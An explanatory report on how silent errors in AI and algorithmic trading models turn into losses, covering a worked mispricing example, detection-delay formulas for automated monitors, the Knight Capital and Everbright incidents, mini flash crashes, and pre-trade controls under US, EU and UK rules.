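# Catching silent AI errors in high-speed trading: the time available, the monitoring and its limits

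## How a wrong model output becomes a trade

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments, choosing the price, size and timing of each order without human approval. Many of the numbers these programs use come from statistical models. Some of these are machine-learning models, which base their predictions on patterns in past data, whereas older programs followed rules written by people. Either kind of model can go wrong and still produce numbers in the right format at the usual rate. The servers pass their health checks, and the trading program turns the numbers into orders. A wrong output that raises no fault signal is called a silent error. How it leads to a loss depends on the steps between the model's output and the market.

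### The order book and the market maker

Most large exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, an electronic list of orders waiting to trade. A limit order names a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept, say 1,000 shares to buy at no more than 500.0 pence. If nobody offers shares at that price or less, the order waits. The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the bid, the lowest among the waiting sell orders is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The midpoint of the bid and ask is a rough measure of the share's current value. A new order that meets the price of a waiting one trades with it immediately, at the waiting order's price. An executed order, or the part of it that executed, is called a fill. A firm can cancel a waiting order, but it cannot undo a fill on its own.

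A market maker keeps both a buy order and a sell order in the book and earns the spread when both fill. It risks the share's value moving while its orders still stand at the old price. Faster traders can then buy from it below the new value, or sell to it above that value, before it cancels. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes this as sniping, a race to trade at a price that everybody can see is out of date. If a faulty model sets a quote at the wrong price, other traders can exploit it in the same way without needing to know why the price is wrong.

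### From market data to position

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body, led by market participants, that writes standards for wholesale markets. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) describes how an illustrative firm that streams currency prices to clients turns data into trades. The system takes in market data, the firm's own positions and text such as news and analysts' reports, and condenses them into signals called features, such as the change in the midpoint over the last second. A second layer of models uses the features to predict prices or client interest, measure the risk of the current position and estimate how far a trade would move the market. Pricing and execution algorithms turn those estimates into quotes and orders. Automated pre-trade controls check each order against limits on price, size and position before it reaches the market.

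A fill then changes the firm's position, which is an input to the next round. In FMSB's example, the second-layer models also update themselves on live market, position and execution data. An order based on a wrong value can therefore affect the data the models use next.

Machine learning can be used at several points in this loop. It forecasts prices and volumes. It also adjusts quotes, sometimes through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. ING's trading desks have developed machine-learning algorithms for automated market-making, according to *AI ‘lab’ or no, banks triangulate towards a common approach*. Machine learning also helps schedule orders. An algorithm that must buy a large quantity over a day splits it into small orders and uses a model's forecast of trading volume to time them.

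In FMSB's example, large language models read the news, but they are too slow for the fast part of trading, so their output stays several steps away from any client or exchange. The firm reduces that output to a signal it can test with older statistical methods. This distance protects less than it seems to, because a sentiment score that updates once a minute stays in memory, and a fast pricing model can use the same wrong score thousands of times before the next update.

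### How far firms use AI in trading

FMSB's review is the most direct account of AI use in wholesale markets in 2026. The most commonly cited use is as an input module, which produces a forecast or liquidity measure for a conventional trading system. As far as FMSB understands, generative AI is not used directly in trading, and no market-facing system runs without human supervision. The review is based on discussions with practitioners from FMSB's own membership, who have some interest in presenting the risks as under control, and it doesn't count firms or systems.

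In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) cites the review for the statement that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and adds that this could change quickly. A reader of the speech alone might conclude that AI is not used anywhere near the order book, but FMSB describes it as much closer, inside price forecasts and quoting. The two accounts are compatible, since an embedded forecast is not an autonomous agent, but the embedded forecast is what matters for silent errors.

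Other evidence is thinner. McAughtry's *GT Survey* reports that 80% of respondents to a trade-magazine poll used AI in some capacity, with 31% of them naming machine learning and 21% large language models, but "some capacity" is too broad to show much about AI's role in orders. Research on trading agents built from language models is plentiful, though it reflects academic interest more than deployment. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies up to the end of September 2026, of which 80 produced tradable actions and tested them by replaying past prices, in simulation, on a benchmark or live. Only 47 of the 80 included explicit transaction costs, and the survey lists latency among the unsolved problems.

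### How fast the loop runs

Aquilina and his co-authors obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest shares over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These included the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner's message beat the first loser's by a median of 46 microseconds (millionths of a second) and a mean of 79. The fastest reaction to an update from the exchange took 29 microseconds.

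Those figures are more than ten years old. The fastest reaction on T7, Deutsche Börse's trading system, is about 2.8 microseconds, according to Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance*, which credits Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). The two exchanges measure between different points, so the ratio of the numbers doesn't show exactly how much faster reactions have become.

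Neural networks can now run fast enough for high-speed trading. The usual test case is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences and, according to NVIDIA, widely used for forecasting in capital markets. STAC, which audits technology benchmarks for the financial industry, times LSTMs on market data. In an earlier STAC audit, the smallest of the three test models took about 5 microseconds on hardware running Myrtle.ai's product VOLLO. In April 2026 the company announced times as low as 2 microseconds in a press release carried by AAP, *Myrtle.ai Halves Latency in Financial Machine Learning Inference Benchmark Record with VOLLO*. Both figures are 99th percentiles, meaning that 99 in 100 predictions finished within that time. They are for benchmark models, and a firm's own model may well be larger and slower.

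A person waiting for a light to come on needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button, which is about 3,000 times as long as the average London race. Reading an alert and working out what it means takes far longer. A quarter of a second of errors would not necessarily ruin a firm, since the average FTSE 100 race was worth about £2 to the winner, but speed makes an error costly by allowing it to be repeated many times.

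### Loud and silent failures

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) sorts software failures by whether standard monitoring detects them. A loud failure produces a signal that triggers an alert, such as a crash, an error code or a timeout. A silent failure returns a success code and passes every health check, but its content is wrong. The paper covers gateway software that passes requests to language models, and its catalogue has only five entries, but one of them applies easily to trading. Two processes read the same conversation history, each added a turn, and each wrote its version back. The second version overwrote the first, and every request reported success. If two processes update a firm's position record in this way, the record loses a fill and the quoting program uses the wrong position.

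Whether an error is silent in this sense depends on what the firm monitors. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that existing signals could reveal with the right monitor from failures that no available signal can distinguish from normal running. A frozen price feed whose messages carry timestamps is an example of the first kind. To detect the second kind, a firm needs a new source of information, such as someone else's record of the same trades.

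Bajaj also offers a number: 53% of verifiable public AI incidents were silent, meaning that no alert fired and somebody found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The sample is 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company post-mortems and the press, of which 19 were silent. (A further 14 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company cases, and the 53% leaves them out.)

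That percentage is too unreliable to use in a risk model. Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer labelled 20 of them and agreed every time, but the reported agreement covers only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation systems, a type that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that type, the share falls to 14 in 31, or 45%. One source is the inquiry into Horizon, a Post Office accounting system from 1999 that is conventional software rather than AI. Even a random sample of 36 would leave a 95% interval from about 37% to 68%, and this sample is far from random. Failures that an alarm caught within minutes seldom reach a court, so they are underrepresented, which raises the silent share. The sample also omits failures that nobody has discovered yet, which lowers it.

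The evidence supports only a modest conclusion, that silent failures are common among AI failures serious enough to enter the public record. The breakdown by type is more useful than the total. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which fits the idea that ordinary monitoring catches server failures but misses errors in what the servers compute.

### Five kinds of silent error

Stale data are market data that are out of date but that the system still treats as current. For example, a feed can freeze on its last value while the connection stays open. No check of format or range will reject that value, because it was a valid price a second ago. If the share trades rarely, the value may even still be correct.

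In a unit or mapping error, the number is correct but the program misinterprets what it refers to. London shares trade in pence, so a program that reads the price as pounds is out by a factor of 100. A price limit will usually catch an error that large. Mapping an instrument's code to the wrong delivery month of a futures contract, or to a company's other class of share, is more dangerous because the resulting price is plausible and usually moves in the right direction.

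With drift, the data and code are correct, but the market has changed so that the inputs, or the relation between inputs and outcomes, no longer match the training data. The error often has no definite starting point, and only comparing predictions with later outcomes reveals it.

A faulty deployment does start at an identifiable time. A new version can reach only seven of eight servers, or a new model can receive its features in the order the old one expected. Each machine still runs valid software, and its status reports show that. Knight Capital's 2012 losses came from a faulty deployment, though the fault was in ordinary order-handling code, not machine learning.

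The remaining case is corrupted computation, where the inputs and the version are right but the arithmetic is wrong. The lost position update is one example, and a defective processor can have the same effect. Computation can also go wrong during training, before a model trades. Bajaj describes an error in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, that used an average where the formula required a separate value for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training appeared normal, and the error went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

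### One mispriced quote

In an invented example, a share stands at 500.0 pence bid and 500.4 ask on two exchanges, A and B, so the midpoint is 500.2. A market maker on exchange A quotes 0.2 pence either side of its model's estimate. The model uses the price of an index future, and after a routine change of contract the system maps that input to the wrong delivery month. The estimate comes out at 499.9, which is 0.3 too low, and the firm's quotes move to 499.7 and 500.1. These are still within about a tenth of a per cent of the market, so only a very tight price limit would stop them.

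The firm is now offering the cheapest shares on either exchange, and buyers take 10,000 of them at 500.1 pence. Suppose the midpoint on exchange B is still 500.2 a few seconds later. The firm has lost 0.1 pence a share, or £10, measured against that midpoint. Traders call this measure the markout. But if the firm's own books value the position at the model's estimate of 499.9, they show the sale as a gain of £20.

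Then the hedging program, which keeps the firm from holding large positions, buys 10,000 shares on exchange B at 500.4. This fixes the loss at 0.3 pence a share, or £30, and returns the position to zero. A limit on position size may therefore never be triggered, however long the error lasts. A market maker's quoting algorithm ordinarily raises its prices when the firm sells more than it buys, to deter further buyers, but here the hedges keep returning the position to zero, so the quote doesn't change.

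Meanwhile, the error has entered the market data. The firm's own ask of 500.1 is now the best on exchange A, which lowers the midpoint there from 500.2 to 500.05. Unless the model excludes the firm's own orders, its inputs will show a falling price. If the model lowers its estimate by the full 0.15, the firm's next ask is 499.95. That is below the waiting bids at 500.0, so the order trades on arrival instead of waiting for a buyer.

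On exchange B the hedging purchases push the price up, and a second model may respond to the rise by buying. FMSB describes this hazard in a hypothetical case about corporate bonds, where a reinforcement-learning agent's own trades move the price, and the agent fails to detect this, treats the movement as a signal and trades faster. Other firms' models also take in the distorted prices, which is one way herding among AI agents could start.

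Such a loop can also correct the error. A well-built model would treat a rush of buyers as evidence that its price was too low, and raise it. Whether the error grows or fades depends on how much weight the model gives each input, and is hard to know in advance. The firm also cannot count on withdrawing the quote once others have noticed it. In the London data, a cancellation won only about 10% of races, partly because few traders tried to cancel. The average race contained about three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel.

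A £30 loss is negligible for a trading firm, but the wrong delivery month affects every model that uses the index future, and the quoting program replaces each order as soon as it fills. If the firm uses that input to quote 200 different shares and loses £30 on each of them every second, it loses £6,000 a second in total.

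## Working out how much time there is to catch an error

The mapping error in the last example costs £6,000 a second, so a firm that can bear a loss of £120,000 has 20 seconds to stop it. The time available, also called the detection window, is the margin divided by the rate at which the error uses it up. The margin is the distance between the firm's current loss or position and its limit. Two delays have to fit into that time. Detection delay runs from the start of the error until a monitor raises an alarm, and reaction delay runs from the alarm until the corrective action takes effect. The condition is:

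detection delay + reaction delay < margin ÷ rate

If a trader needs two minutes to read the alert, find the cause and stop the program, the firm loses £720,000 even when the alarm sounds instantly. To stay within the £120,000 limit with a two-minute reaction, the firm would have to lose less than £1,000 a second, which would mean quoting about a sixth of the size. The alternative is to let a program respond first, such as a kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones.

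The time available depends on the margin left when the error starts. A firm that has already lost £60,000 that morning in ordinary trading has 10 seconds to catch the error instead of 20.

Most firms also have more than one limit, and the time available depends on which one the error reaches first. In the mispricing example, the hedging program keeps the position near zero, so only the loss limit matters. Suppose the hedging program fails as well. If all 200 shares trade near £5 and the firm sells 10,000 of each every second, its short position (shares sold that it will have to buy back) grows by £10 million a second and reaches a £50 million position limit in 5 seconds.

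### A formula for the detection delay

The rate of loss is fairly easy to estimate from order sizes and plausible pricing errors. The detection delay is harder to estimate, because a monitor usually has to separate a small error from ordinary market noise. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) give a formula for this delay in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, and they label the paper preliminary. Its fourth chapter covers when automated monitors can keep an AI agent within its limits, with a trading agent as one example.

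They call the time available the escape time and write it as g₀/ν. Here g₀ is the margin at the agent's normal operating level, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the speed at which the faulty behaviour carries the agent towards the limit. This is the same division as before. They write the expected detection delay as:

Δ × (1/2 + log(1/α) / D)

Δ is the time between checks. The 1/2 is there because an error starts, on average, halfway between two checks. The remaining term is the number of checks it takes to gather enough evidence to raise an alarm.

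At each check, the monitor divides the likelihood of the reading if something is wrong by its likelihood if all is well, and adds the natural logarithm (log) of the result to a running score. Once something is wrong, each check adds an average of D, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler information. The alarm goes off when the score reaches log(1/α), where α is the false alarm level. A smaller α means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, because the score has to reach a higher threshold.

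If the noise follows a normal distribution, D is half the square of the shift, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the noise. A D of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.63 standard deviations, which is too small to detect from a single reading. Halving the shift divides D by four, so the monitor needs four times as many checks.

In the trading example, the limit is on leverage, the ratio of the agent's positions to its capital. The margin is 2 and the faulty behaviour uses up 0.1 a second, so the escape time is 20 seconds. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, with α at 0.001 and D at 0.2. Log(1/0.001) is about 6.9, and dividing by 0.2 gives 34.5 checks. Adding half a check and multiplying by the 0.1-second interval gives an expected delay of about 3.5 seconds. The reaction takes another 0.05 seconds, so the agent has used less than a fifth of its margin when the correction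 takes effect.

With checks every 30 seconds and everything else unchanged, the expected delay is about 1,051 seconds, or 17 and a half minutes, while the time available is still 20 seconds. That delay assumes that each check still adds only 0.2 to the score. In practice, after 30 seconds the agent would have moved 3 units towards a limit that was only 2 units away, so a simple comparison with the limit would reveal the breach at the first check, but only after it had happened. Even a monitor that recognised every error at its first check would be too late for about a third of errors if it checked every 30 seconds, because those errors would start more than 20 seconds before the next check.

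Rearranging the formula also gives the longest interval that works, which in this example is about 0.57 seconds, provided the error lasts long enough for the monitor to detect it. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Expected detection delay | Within 20 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 s | Yes |
| Checks every 0.5 s | 17.5 s | Yes, with little to spare |
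| Checks every 30 s | 1,051 s | No |
| α cut from 0.001 to 1 in 306,000 | 6.4 s | Yes |
| D cut from 0.2 to 0.02 | 34.6 s | No |

The false alarm setting in the original example is too loose for real trading. In the classical theory behind the formula, an α of 0.001 guarantees only that false alarms come at least 1,000 checks apart on average. At ten checks a second, that could mean one every 100 seconds. The setting in the fourth row of the table guarantees an average of at most about one false alarm per eight-and-a-half-hour London trading day, and it adds less than three seconds to the delay. A weak signal adds far more delay than a strict false alarm setting, so finding a measurement on which the error stands out usually helps more than fine-tuning the threshold.

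### What the formula leaves out

Nagaraj and Lee stress that all the numbers in the example are illustrative, and nobody has calibrated the model to a trading firm. They tested the formula only against their own simulations. The delay changed with the threshold almost exactly as predicted, but its size was off by about 14%, or roughly half a second in the trading example. That error matters little when 16 seconds are left over, but more when checks come every 0.5 seconds.

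The agent's leverage can also reach the limit before the escape time, because it moves at random as well as drifting. By the escape time, a breach is more likely than not. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the probability of a breach by any earlier moment. If the random part of the movement has a standard deviation of 0.2 after one second (an invented figure), the chance of a breach is about 8% within 10 seconds, when the drift has used only half the margin, and about 1 in 100,000 within 3.55 seconds. A firm should therefore aim for a total delay well below the escape time, and even further below it for noisier positions.

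Checking more often helps only while each check brings new evidence. Two readings a millisecond apart share much of the same noise, so a monitor that checks 100 times as often won't catch an error 100 times as fast. Adding monitors also helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, ten monitors provide only 1.8 times the information of one, and no number can provide more than twice as much. A risk system and an order monitor that read the same frozen price feed may provide no more information together than either does alone.

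Short errors can escape detection. If a feed freezes for two seconds and then recovers, a monitor that needs 3.5 seconds to detect an error will usually miss it, even if this happens fifty times a day. The model covers only exposures that the firm can still reduce. Nagaraj and Lee treat fills separately because they are irreversible and only a control before the order can prevent them.

Only a program can react in 0.05 seconds. If a person had to react instead, the trading agent's monitor would leave them about 16 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. In the best-documented case, the reaction took far longer than that.

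### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order router, which ran ordinary code, not machine learning. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

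The router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was completely filled and stop sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

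In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete this old function at the same time. It began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

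At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, pre-market orders began triggering automated emails from an internal system that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By the opening at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The error was therefore not strictly silent, since the system produced a fault message an hour and a half before the disaster, but no alarm followed.

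When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. A price limit might have blocked some of the orders, but Knight's limit did not apply to them because they had arrived before the opening for the opening auction.

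The unwanted positions collected in an account that Knight used for fills it could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but breaching it did not stop any orders. Senior staff saw the position building when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and there were so many trades that it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from.

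For the next 45 minutes, Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. At some point (the SEC does not say when), the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

By the time the orders stopped, at about 10:15, the router had turned 212 parent orders into 4 million executions, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. The press release that announced the settlement, SEC (2013), refers to more than 4 million orders, and a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, repeats that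 figure. The settlement order counts 4 million executions and puts the number of orders only at "millions". This report follows the settlement order because it is more detailed and because one order can produce several executions or none, so the two counts are not interchangeable.

After the opening, people at Knight noticed the growing position almost at once. Nearly the whole 45 minutes was reaction delay, so a faster monitor would not have saved the firm. Before the opening, Knight had about 89 minutes to fix one server, but nobody knew it needed fixing.

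Knight had already had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data when trading resumed on Monday, and generated automated quotes from it. That was much closer to a silent error in the strict sense, and it cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after an execution, which made the reaction delay about as short as it can be, but did not apply the lesson to its other systems. Some strategies in one trading group already shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits, but the router had no such control. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the exact problem that had just occurred. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

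### Why the average rate misleads

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $170,000 a second, and 4 million executions over the same period average about 1,500 a second. These figures give a sense of scale, but they are a poor basis for estimating the time available to catch an error.

Knight lost part of the $460 million after the router was stopped. Stopping it kept the firm's positions from growing, but the firm still had to unwind them by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. The SEC's order gives $460 million as the loss the firm eventually realised on the positions, and doesn't divide it between the time the router was running and the unwinding.

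The position grew much faster than the loss. Its two sides added up to $6.65 billion, an average increase of about $2.5 million a second. If it had grown evenly, it would have exceeded the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have reached a $2 million loss limit in about 12 seconds. It would probably have taken longer, because losses tend to show up late in an incident like this. A firm that buys heavily pushes the price up, and its shares look like a gain as long as it values them at that higher price. In 37 of the companies, Knight's executions made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Much of the loss would have become visible only once the buying stopped.

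The position grew unevenly because the failed fix brought in seven more servers. The average rate of loss is therefore likely to be too high for the early minutes and too low for the later ones. The cost of unwinding also tends to rise faster than the position, because each extra block of shares trades at a worse price. If, for illustration, the position had grown evenly and the total cost had risen with its square, stopping the router after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, compared with $153 million at the average rate.

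When an error builds up a position, it is safer to work out the time from the position limit, and to set that limit low enough that the firm could afford to unwind any position within it. The loss rate is the better guide when hedging turns each mistake into a realised loss straight away, as with the mispriced quote.

### Price moves faster than people

So far the rate has come from the firm's own error, but market moves can also use up the margin. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that share prices often jump or collapse too quickly for anyone to intervene. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), reports 18,520 price moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds in US records from 2006 to 2011, or about a dozen per trading day. In each,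 the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without turning back. One example lasted 25 milliseconds.

For comparison, they cite research in which a chess grandmaster took about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king was in checkmate, and they estimate that noticing a danger and physically reacting takes about a second. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made an event rarer by the same factor. When they included shorter events, the sizes no longer followed this pattern.

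Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, and they explain it by crowding. A program that must act within milliseconds can use only a little recent information, so only a few simple strategies are possible. In their model, a trader who looks at the last three price moves, each either up or down, has 16 distinct strategies to choose from. If there are 1,600 traders, about 100 share each strategy, and they buy or sell together. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders instead of its square root, so quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the swings instead of doubling them.

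The speed of these moves is well established, but the explanation is not. The data did not identify the traders, and the 2012 version allows that other explanations might fit. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed the rules and structure of the US market. American shares trade on many exchanges at once, and the rules protect only the best price on each. A trader using an intermarket sweep order can clear several price levels on one exchange without waiting for the others. The price there can therefore jump even if better prices remain further down another exchange's book.

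*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single market order, an order to trade immediately at whatever price is available, caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of these events. It therefore seems unlikely that the usual cause is many programs reacting to one another.

The newest study, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), points the same way. It covered 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 492 of the 2021 events fell on one day, 28 January, during a short squeeze (a rush by traders who had bet against a share to buy it back). The spread typically widened before an event began, and larger price jumps tended to come with smaller trading volumes. Both suggest that waiting orders had become scarce, perhaps because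 traders had cancelled them, so that even a modest market order moved the price a long way. Both people and programs can cancel orders and send market orders.

The 2018 and 2025 papers come from the same research group, so they are not independent confirmation. Henrichs and colleagues also lacked the full order book and did not rule out other mechanisms. Still, the crowding theory now looks doubtful as a general account, and the 18,520 events are not evidence of that many trading algorithm malfunctions.

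The speed of a price move affects the time available more than its cause does. A firm that holds £10 million of a share can lose £80,000 in a 0.8% move before anybody reacts. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of events recovered completely within the next 100 trades, so waiting for the price to come back is risky. The firm should subtract the £80,000 from its margin before dividing by the loss per second. With £120,000 of margin and an error costing £6,000 a second, it would then have less than 7 seconds instead of 20.

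## Limiting and reconciling orders outside the model

Rejecting a bad order before it leaves the firm is the fastest possible reaction, because nothing has traded yet. This pre-trade control does not depend on whether the model is right. It blocks an order for ten million shares whether the cause is drift, a frozen feed or a typing mistake. But a wrong order can still fall within every limit, so firms also use reconciliation, which compares their own record of orders, fills and positions with an independent record.

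### What each limit catches

A price collar blocks any order priced too far from a reference price. With a 2% collar and a reference price of 500 pence, the firm can only send orders priced between 490 and 510 pence. The collar stops gross errors in units, but not the mispriced quotes in the earlier example.

The collar depends on an accurate reference price. If the reference comes from the same frozen feed as the model's input, both the order and the reference are wrong, and the collar can miss the error. If the reference follows the last traded price, the firm's own orders can move it. Under a 1% collar, ten purchases that each pay 1% more than the last raise the price by 10.5% without a breach. The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), require collars that apply over a period of time as well as to single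 orders.

Firms limit the size of an order both in shares and in money. A limit of 10,000 shares allows an order worth £50,000 if the share price is £5, but £5 million if it is £500. A limit in money caps the order's value directly, but the program needs a price to calculate that value, and the check can fail if the price is missing.

A message-rate limit caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations a program can send each second. It catches a loop that places and cancels the same order thousands of times, even if the position never changes because nothing fills. It doesn't catch a single enormous order or a faulty program that trades at an ordinary pace.

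A repeated-order limit switches a strategy off once it has acted a preset number of times. Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, had no effective limit of this kind on 16 August 2013. Its system for arbitrage in exchange-traded funds, which was conventional software, generated 26,082 unintended purchase orders in about two seconds. According to the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the orders totalled 23.4 billion yuan, of which 7.27 billion yuan filled. The commission found that the program that created the orders had a fault and that the program that sent them had not properly checked them against the money available. The average order was about 900,000 yuan, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let most of them through.

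### How quickly a total cap stops a fault

Everbright's orders were dangerous because of their combined size, which only a limit on total exposure checks directly. Suppose a firm caps each order at $100,000 and sends up to 100 orders a second. If a fault makes every order the maximum size, the firm's exposure grows by $10 million a second. A trader who needs two minutes to stop the program would face $1.2 billion of trades, all within the order cap. A $5 million cap on total exposure would stop the program after 50 orders, or half a second.

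That half-second depends on whether the firm counts orders when it sends them or only when they are filled. If it counts only fills, and reports of fills take 0.2 seconds to come back, the firm sends another 20 orders before its total is up to date and ends up $2 million over its cap. The EU standards require firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

Counting waiting orders is a problem for market makers, though. A firm that quotes $100,000 on each side of 30 stocks has $6 million of orders in the market before it trades. One remedy is to count the worst case in each direction. If all the purchases fill and none of the sales do, the firm owns $3 million of stock, which is within the cap.

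A cap on the net position would still not stop the mispricing example, where the firm sells about £10 million of shares a second and buys the same amount back. A cap of £50 million on the total value traded in any ten seconds would stop it after 2.5 seconds, with a loss of £15,000. The same fault at a hundredth of the size would stay far below that cap and lose over £1.8 million in a London trading day.

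### Where the checks sit and the time they take

A firm's order limits are safer in a separate gateway that every order must pass through than inside the trading program, where a faulty deployment can break the program and its limits together. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates trading firms in the UK, looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them at an internal gateway, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls.

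The finding is only partly reassuring, because the FCA worked from the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. These are better evidence of how a control should work than of how it performs during a failure.

Few public measurements exist of the delay these checks add, so the times in the table are rough engineering estimates. A modern processor compares two numbers in about a nanosecond and fetches a number from main memory in about 100 nanoseconds. Sending the order through another machine usually takes longer than the check.

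| Check | Error it catches | Usual place | Time added to an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Wrong units, wild model output | Gateway, with its own price source | Under 1 microsecond |
| Order size | Typing mistakes, quantity in the wrong field | Order-entry screen and gateway | Under 1 microsecond |
| Message rate | Loops of orders and cancellations | Gateway | Under 1 microsecond |
| Repeated orders | Duplicates, endless retries | Gateway or order router | Under 1 microsecond |
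| Total exposure | Acceptable orders that add up to too much | Gateway or central risk server | Under 1 microsecond on one machine, several across machines |
| Orders in against orders out | Oversized or missing child orders | Router, or alongside it | Under 1 microsecond in the router, none alongside |
| Fills and positions | Lost updates, missed fills | Separate system fed by the exchange or clearer | None |
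| Profit attribution | Wrong valuations, mispriced quotes | Separate system with independent prices | None |

A microsecond of delay is tolerable compared with the 46 microseconds by which the winner won the median London race. It matters more on an exchange where the fastest firms react in 2.8 microseconds, and a central count of exposure is the hardest check to fit into the available time there.

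A firm with eight trading servers can avoid querying a central counter by dividing the allowance among them. Each server gets $625,000 of the $5 million and keeps its own count. If one server malfunctions, it can send six orders of $100,000 before its limit blocks the seventh. But a busy server may use up its allowance and stop legitimate trading while the others have plenty left.

### What the American, EU and UK rules require

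The American rule on pre-trade controls is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which dates from November 2010, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct market access, and covers the clients who trade through them. The firms' controls must reject orders that would take the firm or a client over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

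The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception. Its surveillance staff must receive reports of fills immediately, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule lets the firm set the level of each limit.

The EU regulation is more specific about the types of control. Article 15 requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on messages. It also requires a throttle that disables the system after a preset number of repeated executions until a designated staff member switches it back on. The firm must automatically block orders that threaten its own risk limits. It may release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

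Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor algorithmic trading in real time. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. In the invented example, without a total cap, $50 million of trades would go through in the five seconds before anyone received the alert. The European Commission treats five seconds as an outer limit, since the regulation's preamble calls for alerts as close to instantaneous as the technology allows. The deadline covers only the alert, and the article requires remedial action "as soon as possible" afterwards.

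Article 17 requires firms to monitor their market and credit risk continuously after trades. Firms must also reconcile their trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers, clearing firms and data providers, in real time if those parties supply them in real time.

The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the UK and EU versions of Articles 15 and 16 still match in substance. Both articles are dated 1 January 2021 in the FCA's online copy, *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017). The chapter's latest amendment, from October 2025, concerns the annual self-assessment in Article 9.

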